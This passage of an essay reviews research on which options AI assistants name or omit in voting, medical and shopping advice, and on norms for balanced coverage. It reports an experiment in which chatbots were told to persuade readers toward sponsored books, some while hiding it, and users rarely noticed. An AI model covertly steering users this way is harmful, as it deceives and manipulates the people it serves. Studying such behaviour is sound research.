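A German test from the same year comes closer than the Dutch test, which required a ranking, to measuring whether a party is mentioned at all, because it used open questions and examined which parties the answers covered. Weinmann and Allen (2025), in *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a report for the organisation Democracy Reporting International, put 22 questions to six chatbots in German and English on January 21 and 22, 2025, a month before the federal election. Seven of the questions were political, and six of those stated a concern,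 such as immigration, climate change or police violence, and asked which party to vote for.

Weinmann and Allen counted an answer as unbiased if it gave the positions of most of the seven main parties. They also accepted gaps if the missing party varied between answers, since not every party has a strong position on every subject. The answers they labelled "biased" therefore came mostly from chatbots that kept leaving out the same party.

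| Chatbot | Answers rated biased, out of 14 | Party it tended to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 12 | BSW |
| Perplexity | 12 | BSW and Die Linke |
| ChatGPT 4.0 Turbo | 10 | BSW |
| Copilot | 9 | Die Linke, in German |
| Grok | 2 | None consistently |
| Gemini | 0 | Declined every question |

Both parties are on the left. The conservative CDU and the far-right AfD got equal coverage, so the chatbots weren't simply leaving out parties far from the centre. (Gemini's perfect score reflects the scoring rule. An assistant that declines to answer omits all seven parties, but it treats them alike.)

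A lack of training data might explain the gap for BSW, which the politician Sahra Wagenknecht founded only in January 2024, but it can't explain the gap for Die Linke, which dates from 2007. Also, when Weinmann and Allen asked which candidates were running, the chatbots that answered typically listed those of the major parties, including Jan van Aken of Die Linke and Wagenknecht of BSW. So at least some of the chatbots could name both parties but didn't mention them when a voter asked about immigration.

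Much smaller parties did worse. When asked about candidates, only ChatGPT 4.0, answering in German, listed all the parties standing, including Volt and the Free Voters. But it also tied for the most biased answers on the issues, so it evidently didn't use a complete list when giving advice, even though it could produce one.

These results are nearly two years old. Each is based on one answer per question and language, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. The label also covers a few answers that were partisan in a different way, such as recommending the Greens or the Social Democrats to voters worried about the climate.

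### Mental-health treatments

In *Curbside Chatbots*, a mental-health audit from November 2026, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues asked chatbots what they thought of the treatments missing from their advice. This makes it the best available evidence on causes, since neither election test included the equivalent question about missing parties. The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions, 17 of them about conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and binge-eating disorder. The other two described ordinary stress and recent grief, for which treatment was probably unnecessary.

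They wrote each case in three versions, from a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Five questions could follow. An open one asked what the model would recommend, and the others asked whether it would recommend any medications, any therapy, any procedures or any apps. With 41 models and three repeats, that makes

19 cases × 3 askers × 5 questions × 3 repeats × 41 models = 35,055 answers.

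In a separate task, 29 of the models rated treatments from long lists for the same cases, on a scale from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (one of the first to consider). The lists included discredited practices such as lobotomy, and an option to do nothing.

Flathers and colleagues used no answer key, because psychiatrists often disagree about the right treatment. They compared the models' recommendations with the models' own ratings of the treatments. This can show that a model leaves out a treatment it rates highly, but not that it wrongly gives a good treatment a low rating, because the ratings are not an independent standard.

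#### What the answers named

Each answer named about 14 treatments or other resources. The answers recommended 85 percent of these, advised against 9 percent, and were neutral or mixed about the rest. The table gives medians over the 17 conditions, combining answers to the open question with answers to the question about that kind of treatment.

| Kind of treatment | Options on the list | Options recommended in at least 5% of answers | Rate for the most recommended option |
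|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 69 | 7 | 84% |
| Medication | 139 | 11 | 60% |
| Digital tools | 101 | 12 | 44% |
| Procedures | 34 | 3 | 25% |

The models agreed most on therapies. They recommended dialectical behaviour therapy in 98.5 percent of the relevant answers about borderline personality disorder, and the eye-movement therapy EMDR in 92.4 percent of those about PTSD. Most of the options they rarely recommended were presumably wrong for the condition. Models generally recommended a treatment more often when they rated it higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.57.

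The models also generally recommended fewer interventions when there was little to treat. When asked the open question, they recommended an average of 1.6 for stress and 5.0 for grief, compared with 11.8 across all cases.

The models' answers to the open question left out many treatments that the models had rated acceptable. On the narrower questions, which asked about a kind of treatment, the models recommended 777 treatment-case pairs in at least 5 percent of answers, compared with 239 on the open question. They had rated 136 of the 777 and 8 of the 239 below zero, which leaves 641 and 231 rated zero or better. At least 410 acceptable pairs therefore reached the 5 percent threshold only when the user asked about a kind of treatment.

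Many of the omitted options are second choices that a reasonable answer can skip. But someone who asks only "What would you recommend for me?" will not hear of them, even though the models clearly have information about them.

#### The only approved drug for binge eating

Lisdexamfetamine is the clearest case of a treatment that models have information about and rate well but still leave out of their answers. This stimulant is the only medication that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder, and the approval is a standard for judging its suitability independently of the models' ratings. The table shows how often the answers recommended it.

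| Who asked | Open question | Question about medications |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

All 41 models named the drug at some point, so lack of knowledge does not explain the omissions. Their answers did not treat it as unsuitable either. No answer to the medication question advised against it, and 20 of the models that never recommended it to patients on the open question gave it an average rating of +2.2 for those same patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it in all three answers to clinicians and in none of the three to patients. Only four models recommended it to all three kinds of asker: Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

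The comparison between clinicians and patients has a weakness, because the clinician's version of each case always named the diagnosis, while most of the patients' versions only described symptoms. The patient's condition might therefore have been less clear to the models. But this can't explain why the rate rose from 18 to 79 percent when the patient's question mentioned medications, because the description was identical in both of the patient's questions.

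Caution might explain the omission. The models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks, and a patient's account of binge eating may fit more than one of these conditions. Flathers and colleagues argue that a model should recommend the drug only if it can tell them apart. But an assistant can also be careful by telling patients that an approved drug exists and sending them to a doctor to discuss it, much as doctors are expected to mention reasonable alternatives. When answers to patients and caregivers named lisdexamfetamine, 191 of 265 mentions referred to a prescriber and only 4 gave a dose.

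#### Treatments held back for later

Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, has a similar gap with a different cause. The models recommended it in 95 percent of answers about procedures but in only 13 percent of answers to the open question. They rated it −1.8 as a first choice, and 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned it reserved it for illness that other treatments hadn't helped. Here the models left out a treatment that they judged unsuitable at this stage, and they were probably right to, since nothing in most of the case descriptions suggested that earlier treatments had failed. (The lay version of the procedure question gave brain stimulation as an example, which may have raised the 95 percent.)

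A treatment rated below zero can still be suitable for some patients. For OCD, the models rated the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone at −0.4 to −0.3, yet recommended them in about 84 percent of answers to clinicians who asked the open question or the one about medications. Nearly all of these mentions suggested adding the drugs if the usual treatment worked only in part. The drugs came up in 13 to 19 percent of answers to patients and caregivers. Leaving them out might be a serious omission for a patient whose first drug has already failed, but the ratings would make it look justified because they apply only to first choices. A version of the audit that included treatment histories could test this.

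Counting errors should have little effect on the main figures. A language model extracted the treatments from the answers, and on a test sample it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. Results for single models are much less certain, because each model gave only three answers for each combination of case, asker and question. The models also ran through the API without search, so answers in a consumer app might include different treatments.

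### Missing procedures in general practice

The mental-health audit mostly lacks an independent standard, but an earlier medical benchmark had one. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the records of 70 real outpatients in China. General practitioners had written the correct diagnosis and treatment for each case in advance, and experienced practitioners scored the models' plans against those answers.

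Surgery and other procedures were often missing. Depending on the model, 13 to 20 percent of the plans had gaps in treatments other than drugs, averaging about 16 percent. In cases of heart and kidney disease, for example, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro left out dialysis or heart procedures that fitted the stage of the disease. The rate among patients who needed a procedure is probably higher than 16 percent, because Li and colleagues divided by all 70 cases, and some of those patients, such as people with mildly raised blood pressure, may not have needed one.

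The models left out drugs as well as non-drug options. They omitted an essential drug in about 25 percent of plans on average, from 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case of severe acute pancreatitis, nine of the ten models omitted two kinds of drug that the doctors considered necessary.

The benchmark shows that the models left out suitable treatments but not why, because Li and colleagues didn't ask the models about the omissions afterward. The models tested are also several generations old. The mental-health audit found that even current models almost never mention procedures when answering open questions, but procedures are seldom a first choice in psychiatry, whereas a patient with failing kidneys may need dialysis soon. Repeating the 70 cases with current models, then asking about each missing treatment, would show how much of the problem remains.

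### Apps and the companies behind them

In the mental-health audit, models asked for an app recommended Headspace and Calm, two widely downloaded and well-funded meditation apps, for all 19 cases. One of the two was the most recommended digital tool in seven cases, mostly those for which no specialised tool exists.

Whether the models recommended an app depended mostly on the question. For the person under ordinary stress, 84 percent of answers to the question about apps recommended Headspace, compared with 6.5 percent of answers to the open question. For the grieving person, the figures for Calm were 84 and 1.1 percent. The models gave Headspace a good rating for stress, +2.2, but rated using no app above +2.6. Asking about apps thus led them to recommend one that they rated slightly lower than using none, even though the question allowed them to answer no.

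It is less clear whether this pushes out better apps. For a typical condition, only about 12 of the 101 listed digital tools were recommended in at least 5 percent of answers. Many of the rest treat other problems, and some no longer exist, so leaving them out is not a mistake. General relaxation apps may also suit many people moderately well.

Flathers and colleagues point out that such a pattern could come from companies' efforts to influence AI answers or from the apps' frequent appearance in training text. The second explanation would fit the advantage that much-searched brands have in shopping advice. An auditor could go further by having clinicians list the suitable apps for one condition, such as insomnia, and then measuring how often AI answers omit each one.

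Resources from the US Department of Veterans Affairs or the Department of Defense did appear in 11 percent of the answers about apps. But Flathers and colleagues sent all the requests in American English from American accounts. The answers cited the FDA in 20 percent of cases and any other country's regulator in fewer than 0.1 percent. People in other countries have different options, so an answer that covers the American ones well could omit most of the services available to them.

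An answer can also name a treatment but leave out other sources of it. Of the answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, 85 percent of those to patients and caregivers used the brand name Vyvanse, compared with 67 percent of those to clinicians. A third of the mentions to patients and caregivers gave only the brand name, so those readers had no indication that another company might sell the same drug.

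## Whether being named changes what people choose

Leaving an option out harms people only if a mention would have changed their choice. A patient with binge-eating disorder may hear of lisdexamfetamine from a doctor anyway, and a voter will see every party on the ballot paper. How often an assistant leaves options out therefore doesn't show how much the omissions affect what people choose.

### What an experiment would have to vary

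Take the eight accounting programs that suit the shop owner. For each participant, a researcher would pick two of the eight at random, and the assistant would describe both in equally neutral terms. Participants would then choose a program, and they could still find the other six if they looked. For any program X,

effect of a mention = P(chooses X | answer names X) − P(chooses X | answer doesn't name X).

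If 30 percent of participants chose each program when the answer named it and 6 percent when it didn't, the effect of naming would be 24 percentage points. Drawing the named program at random matters because real assistants fit their answers to the question, so people who hear of a program may already have been more likely to want it. Neutral wording keeps the effect of the answer's stance out of the result. Recommending one of the two programs to another group would show how much stance adds.

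No experiment with AI assistants from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated mention from stance in this way. In November 2026, Iannelli and Ai wrote that randomizing which of several suitable products an assistant names was still an open task. The method is not especially difficult. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned fictional names to coffees and hotels and varied only the explanations participants read. A test of mentions would keep the explanations fixed and vary which items appear.

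### An experiment with 2,012 book readers

The experiment closest to this question varied the prominence of options and the stance taken toward them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored, so a participant choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

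| How the system treated sponsored books | Participants who picked one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

When the chat described the books neutrally, people chose the first one about seven percentage points more often than expected by chance. Persuasion had a much larger effect than order, adding another 34 points.

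The experiment doesn't measure how being mentioned affects people's choices, because the chatbot suggested both sponsored and ordinary books. Each of its searches returned five of the 5,495 books, and participants presumably couldn't choose a book it never showed them. Salvi and colleagues had also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. So omission probably ruled a book out completely, but only because of how the researchers set up the shop.

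Some of the persuasion came close to omission. Models told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Participants were also more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model described the others flatly or added caveats to them. The models chose these tactics themselves, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that how much space an option gets may matter more than where it appears in the answer.

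Participants seldom noticed the steering. With neutral descriptions, they identified sponsored books with an average accuracy of 3.6 percent, counting those who noticed nothing as zero. A similar share of each group (30 to 39 percent) kept their book instead of taking a dollar. The stakes were low, though, and each person made only one choice. People might check more alternatives before buying accounting software for a business.

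### Experiments that vary something else

Other experiments with assistants mostly vary the assistant's stance or whether people use AI at all. An early proof of concept, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), used a GPT-4 assistant to steer shoppers towards one product. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. Neither experiment compares mentioning an option neutrally with leaving it out.

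Political experiments have the same limitation. Nature Asia reports a study that randomly matched 2,306 Americans with chatbots arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate than on those who already agreed. A longer field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), enrolled 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. A shift after one conversation may therefore not last through a campaign.

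Voter guides come closer to ordinary advice. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to discuss their priorities with a chatbot, and quotes the researchers as saying that it had big effects on knowledge. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), which covered 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide reported higher intentions to vote. Neither effect necessarily means that people changed which side they supported.

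*Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined omitted information, but with a model as the reader. GPT-6 Luna played a non-expert who read an assistant's reply and made a plan. When one type of stored user preference affected the reply, 23 percent of the plans were harmful or uninformed, compared with 20 percent in the baseline. Other types made no clear difference. The simulated reader could fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a person new to the subject often can't do.

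### What shoppers do after an answer

The best comparison of neutral mentions with recommendations is observational. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their browsing. They looked at brands the person hadn't recently searched for or visited, and compared the week after an answer with the same person's earlier weeks. The table shows the increases in percentage points.

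| Action within seven days | After a neutral mention | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Google search for the brand | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Visit to the brand's own site | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Visit to the brand's page at a retailer | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A neutral mention was thus followed by some extra interest, but less than half as much as a recommendation was. General interest in the product can't explain most of the effect of recommendations, because searches for comparable brands that the same answers left out rose by only 0.6 points. The order of brands again seemed to matter little. Across all mentions, searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand in an answer, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for later ones.

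An experiment would need different neutral mentions, because these include passing remarks such as "you can use Samsung Pay", which hardly present an option to someone making a choice. A neutral entry on a list of suitable phones might have a larger effect. The measured effect could also be too large, because a person may become interested in a brand during the conversation and lead the assistant to name it. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomized design could rule this out.

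Their November study tracked visits to individual product pages. On 44 percent of the days when shoppers opened a product page at a store the assistant had named, they viewed a product from the answer they had received. When the researchers substituted another person's answer about the same store and kind of product, the figure fell to 1.5 percent. The names in an answer strongly predict which pages people open. However, the substitution doesn't fully account for each shopper's needs, so some people might have found the same product without the assistant.

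Visits to the named product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers, so about 98 of every 100 answers still led to no such visit. Neither study could observe purchases. Some visitors may not have bought the product, and other people may have bought it in a physical shop or after the study's one-day window.

### Search rankings and party visibility

Research on elections began with search engines and news rather than chatbots. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published a well-known study of search rankings and voters in 2015. According to Damião and colleagues, this line of work shows that rankings biased towards one candidate can shift the voting intentions of up to 20 percent of undecided voters.

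The 20 percent figure is an upper limit and applies only to undecided voters. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided, 20 percent of them is 2 percent of all voters. The experiments also measured stated intentions rather than votes, and people outside an experiment get political information from many other places. A more serious problem with applying the results to assistants is that a ranking makes some pages more prominent without removing the rest. If the higher pages favor one candidate, the ranking also changes the stance of what people are likely to read. The experiments therefore support the idea that selecting information can influence undecided people, but they don't measure what happens when an answer never names a party.

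Outside experiments, the link between search results and votes is harder to interpret. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, searched for all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Features of the search results predicted how well candidates did. The team had expected more prominent links to news media to go with more support, but for women they went with worse electoral results. Since every search contained a candidate's name, the study also concerns what people find about a candidate they already know of.

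Studies of news coverage address party visibility more directly. Rohrbach and colleagues cite Hopmann and colleagues (2010), among others, for the finding that parties with more media visibility tend to do better in elections. Visibility may win votes, but journalists also have good reason to write more about a party that is gaining support, so the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

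There is little evidence on whether conversational assistants set the agenda as news does. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days about the most important issues they saw on voice assistants, social media and news websites. The results didn't support its hypotheses about how an assistant's choice of issues affects users. People who got news from voice assistants were less likely to agree on the country's most important issues than people who used the other channels, which could mean that assistants give people less of a shared picture of the news. The study is limited evidence about advice, because it covered news issues rather than options, and a voice assistant that reads out news is rather different from a chatbot that gives advice.

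### What carries over to chatbots

A mention can change a choice only if the person wouldn't have considered the option anyway. In a simple version of this idea,

effect of a mention = (1 − *a*) × *c*,

where *a* is the chance that the person would have considered the option without the assistant, and *c* is the chance of choosing it once considered. Let *c* be 20 percent. For a large party that 90 percent of voters would consider anyway, a mention adds 2 points. For a new accounting program that only 5 percent of shop owners would consider, it adds 19. The formula leaves out any effect that a mention has on people's opinion of the option.

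Iannelli and Ai found no sign of a larger effect for less familiar brands. The correlation between a brand's Wikipedia page views and the effect of a mention was close to zero. But their main list consisted of widely recognised consumer brands, all of which probably have a high *a*, so the study couldn't test the effect of a mention on programs or parties that people have never heard of.

Assistants may make people less likely to look for options an answer leaves out. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that people who saw an AI summary in Google's results clicked on links to other websites less often than people who didn't. Readers may also mistake a partial list for a complete one. In a CyberScoop article, an interviewee named Sanchez warns that voters who read only about the Republican and the Democrat may think nobody else is running.

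The effect found in undecided voters probably runs in the same direction for chatbots, but a chatbot's answer differs from a page of ranked links in too many ways for the 20 percent figure to apply.

### How many people ask for voting advice

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, a survey described by de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask an AI chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Ten percent said they were likely to, 13 percent said they might and 77 percent said they were unlikely to. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2 percent were likely to ask, compared with 5.9 percent of those 55 and over. The researchers' estimate of 1.8 million people nationwide seems too high, because it is about a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children.

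American figures from 2026 show how much the wording matters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) puts the share of voters who will actively seek information from chatbots at 15 percent. In October, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8 percent of adults were doing so. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40 percent of those users wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which comes to about 3 percent of all adults. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate.

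If 3 percent of voters ask for such suggestions and a mention changes the choice of one in twenty of them, mentions change 0.15 percent of votes. That would matter only in a very close race. These surveys don't count everyone who reads an AI summary in an ordinary search engine, and the number of users may grow. Shopping advice already reaches more people. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

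In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German survey respondents. Following its advice would have brought most of them closer to a party that shared their views, especially those with little political interest or formal education. But Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW. The study calculates the effect of following the advice but doesn't show that people would follow it.

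### When mentions reinforce popularity

If assistants mention popular options more often, and being mentioned attracts customers, assistants could make those options even more popular. Whether they do depends on how unequal the mentions are, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

Two options have popularity *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4. The leader's mention share is

*m* = *p*ᵍ / (*p*ᵍ + *q*ᵍ),

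where a higher *g* concentrates mentions more heavily on the leader. In each round, 30 percent of choices follow the mentions and the other 70 percent follow existing popularity:

new *p* = 0.7*p* + 0.3*m*.

| *g* | Leader's first mention share | Popularity after one round | Popularity after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.52 |

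The change in each round is 0.3 × (*m* − *p*), so the leader gains only when its mention share exceeds its popularity. At *g* = 0.5, the assistant still names the leader more often, but the leader's popularity falls. Popularity bias in mentions is therefore not enough to create a feedback loop. Among brands that the models know well, audits found that mentions were spread more evenly than sales or searches, which would correspond to a *g* below 1.

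The conclusion could be different if people follow recommendations rather than mentions. An assistant that names both options but always recommends the leader has an *m* of 1 for those people, and the leader's popularity rises to 0.72 in one round. The loop is also fast because of the assumption that 30 percent of choices follow the mentions. If only 3 percent did, the leader's popularity would reach 0.603 after one round with *g* = 2.

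The model also describes new options poorly. With *g* = 0.5, an option with 1 percent of the popularity would get 9 percent of the mentions and grow quickly, but a real assistant may have no information about it. If the assistant never mentions the option, it has to win its first customers some other way.

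## Whether AI advice should give balanced coverage

If an assistant has room to name only two accounting programs, a developer who wants balanced picks could mean at least four things. Under *equal mention*, the assistant names every option in the choice set equally often. Under *proportional mention*, it names each option in proportion to its votes, sales or other support. Under *reasonable alternatives*, it names all the options that suit the person in every answer. Under *fair exposure*, it may leave some suitable options out of a single answer, but it gives equally suitable options equal attention over many answers.

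The idea of fair exposure comes from research on search rankings. The other norms have counterparts in broadcasting and medical law, where regulators and judges have had to settle difficult questions, such as how to treat a new political party.

### Equal time and complete lists

The best-known rule of equal treatment is the American equal-time rule, in the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*. A broadcaster that lets one legally qualified candidate use its station must give every other candidate for that office an equal opportunity. The broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2026), explains that rivals are entitled to comparable time and placement rather than identical airtime, so a slot with a tiny audience wouldn't make up for a rival's popular one.

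The rule is a weaker precedent for equal mention than its name suggests. It applies when candidates themselves appear, and rivals must request their airtime. Since 1959 it has exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews and on-the-spot coverage of news events. An assistant's description of the parties is more like a news report than a campaign appearance, and a news report can cover two of ten candidates without entitling the other eight to airtime. Congress also suspended the rule for the 1960 presidential race, when Kennedy and Nixon held televised debates.

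British broadcasting has a closer precedent. *Section six* (2024), the election rules of the UK media regulator Ofcom, requires a report on a constituency to list all the candidates standing there and their parties. A radio station that repeats the report on the same day may read the list once and then direct listeners to a website that has it.

This rule covers only who is mentioned. A separate rule sets how much coverage parties get, according to their support, so a candidate with hardly any supporters may only be listed by name. An assistant could similarly name every party that is standing but discuss only some of them at length.

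### Past votes and current polls

Ofcom's separate rule is a form of proportional mention, although it concerns amounts of coverage. Broadcasters must give parties "due weight" during an election, taking into account past results, current support or both. They must also consider giving coverage to parties with significant views, so the weight isn't a strict quota. Ofcom (2025) puts more weight on past results than on opinion polls. It publishes a yearly digest of both, and its *Note to Broadcasters* (2026) adds that broadcasters may need to consider newer evidence when a by-election follows the digest.

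Under section 5 of Germany's Parties Act, in the English text of Leiden University's *Germany* (2004), a public authority that provides facilities to one political party must treat all parties equally. It may vary how much it provides according to a party's importance, judged mainly by earlier election results, but a party with a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party.

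To see the effect of that floor, suppose the Oak, Elm, Birch and Pine parties won 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes, and an assistant names two parties per answer on average. Strict proportion would give them mention rates of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. If all four have parliamentary groups and none may get less than half of Oak's rate, the rates become about 73, 55, 36 and 36 percent. Pine's rate nearly doubles, while the larger parties lose about 4 to 7 points each.

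The Act covers services from public authorities, so applying it to chatbots is only an analogy. German courts apply a related principle, graduated equality of opportunity, to public broadcasters. *Administrative courts rule on access to public broadcasters' election debates* (Etteldorf, 2025) describes two rulings from February 5, 2025, about BSW, Sahra Wagenknecht's party. BSW had not existed at the 2021 election but was polling at 4 to 6 percent. A court in Cologne let one broadcaster leave BSW out of a programme with the leaders of the four strongest parties, because the programme was about who might become chancellor. The administrative court of Baden-Württemberg ordered another broadcaster to admit BSW to two programmes, because those programmes included the liberal FDP, which was doing no better in the polls.

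Both courts took recent polls into account, which matters a lot for new parties. An assistant that relied only on the 2021 result would have had no reason to mention BSW. The rulings also suggest that fairness depends on the question. An answer about who might become chancellor can reasonably leave out a party that may not win any seats. But if an answer about which parties may enter parliament names one party with 5 percent support, it should name the others with about the same support.

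German parties have no general right to be named on television. In Brandenburg's 2019 state election, the Animal Protection Party won 2.6 percent of the vote, and the regional broadcaster put it under "Other" in some of its graphics. Before the next election, a court ordered the broadcaster to show the party's result separately if it reached 2 percent. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order in an interim decision in September 2024, holding that the broadcaster's editorial freedom outweighed the party's wish to be mentioned (Etteldorf, 2024, *Federal Constitutional Court rules in dispute over public broadcasters' presentation*). The court also considered the publicity largely irrelevant once voting was over, so the decision is a poor guide to coverage before a vote.

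### The doctor's duty to name alternatives

The clearest statement of the norm of reasonable alternatives is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, so there was a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about the risk or discuss a caesarean, and the baby was injured. The doctor testified that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

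The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". The doctor may still recommend one option and explain why, but may not leave out reasonable alternatives to protect that recommendation.

The court later decided how to tell which alternatives are reasonable, in *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023). It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor considers reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor doesn't have to mention them. The doctor must discuss all four reasonable treatments, and also the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

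The case concerned Neil McCulloch, who died after a cardiologist decided he didn't need an anti-inflammatory drug that other doctors would have prescribed. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024) records that the family's lawyer argued that the doctor has the information, so under this test it may never reach the patient. The court rejected the argument, partly to avoid bombarding patients with information and partly because doctors would otherwise have to discuss treatments they considered inappropriate.

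The report of the case also gives a small example of how a known option gets an advantage. The cardiologist thought neither anti-inflammatory drugs nor draining fluid from around McCulloch's heart was a reasonable treatment. But McCulloch had already heard of the draining procedure, and the cardiologist discussed it with him, while she never discussed the drugs.

These duties apply to doctors, not chatbots, but they help distinguish a defensible omission from a careless one. *McCulloch* protects a doctor who has considered a treatment and ruled it out on grounds that other doctors would accept. Most answers to patients with binge-eating disorder omitted lisdexamfetamine, but this doesn't look like a considered rejection, because models that left it out still rated it highly.

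### Fair exposure over many answers

Search researchers met the problem of limited room years before chatbots did. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, assumed that attention falls with each place in a ranking, for example according to

attention at place *j* = 1 / log₂(1 + *j*).

In their example, six job applicants have relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.75, and the three men all score higher than the three women. Ranking the applicants by score gives the men an average attention of 0.71 and the women 0.39. The women's average attention is therefore 45 percent lower than the men's, although their average relevance is only 4 percent lower. One remedy is to choose the ranking at random, with probabilities set so that each group gets attention in proportion to its relevance.

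Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply a similar idea to individuals and to a series of rankings. A single ranking can't be fair to two equally relevant people, because one of them has to come first. Over the whole series, however, each person's total attention can be proportional to total relevance:

total attentionᵢ / total relevanceᵢ = the same value for every *i*.

For an assistant that names two of eight equally suitable programs, this would mean naming each program in a quarter of its answers.

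Rotating which programs are mentioned can put a person who asks only once at a disadvantage. Suppose one program scores 90 for suitability, seven others score 70, and each answer names two programs, with mentions proportional to scores. The best program then appears in 2 × 90 / 580 = 31 percent of answers, and the better of the two programs an owner hears about scores 76 on average. If the assistant always named the best program, every owner would hear about one that scores 90. If the other seven score 89, the average loss from rotation falls from 14 points to less than one.

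Rotating options does little harm when they are nearly equal and a lot when one is clearly better. A sensible rule would be to rotate only options whose scores differ by less than the likely error in the scores.

### The argument for a norm

The case for holding assistants to any of these norms can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Being named affects what people choose.
2. A few assistants advise very many people, so one skew repeats.
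3. The skew doesn't track what serves the person who asks.
4. That person can't see what is missing.

If all four are true, developers have a reason to care about which options their assistants name, even when every answer is accurate.

The premises don't all concern the same people's interests. Suppose 1,000 shop owners each ask a different friend, and every friend names two of the eight suitable programs. If the friends' favourites are evenly spread, each program gets about 250 mentions. If all the owners instead ask one assistant that always names the same two programs, those two get 1,000 mentions each and the other six get none. As long as the eight programs are equally good, the owners are no worse off than if they had asked friends. The companies behind the other six programs are worse off, and later buyers may be too if those companies close.

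The omitted options therefore have a complaint when the same omissions are repeated, while the person asking has one when the advice fits poorly or its omissions are hidden. Research on recommender systems similarly distinguishes producer fairness from consumer fairness, as Monaco and colleagues note. How much each complaint counts depends on the subject. A treatment has no interests, so only the patient's complaint matters. A software company has an interest in being named but hardly a right to free publicity. Political parties have the strongest claim, because an election is fair only if they can compete on reasonable terms.

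#### Whether attention can be wrong when every statement is true

The argument assumes that an answer can be at fault without containing anything false. In *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience* (2021), Jessie Munton similarly argues that someone who has only true and well-supported beliefs about a group can still be prejudiced if some of those beliefs are too prominent in their thinking. In *Salience Principles for Democracy* (2022), Susanna Siegel considers what journalists should make salient to the public, a question that accuracy alone can't settle.

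An answer always has to direct attention somewhere, but some ways of doing so can still be wrong, because the question often supplies a standard. If a tenant asks which parties would cap rents and two would, an accurate answer about only one of them fails the tenant. *Montgomery* treats a doctor's silence in much the same way. But the argument from salience doesn't favour equal mention in particular. When the question states a need, the standard is closer to mentioning the reasonable alternatives for meeting it.

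### Objections to the premises

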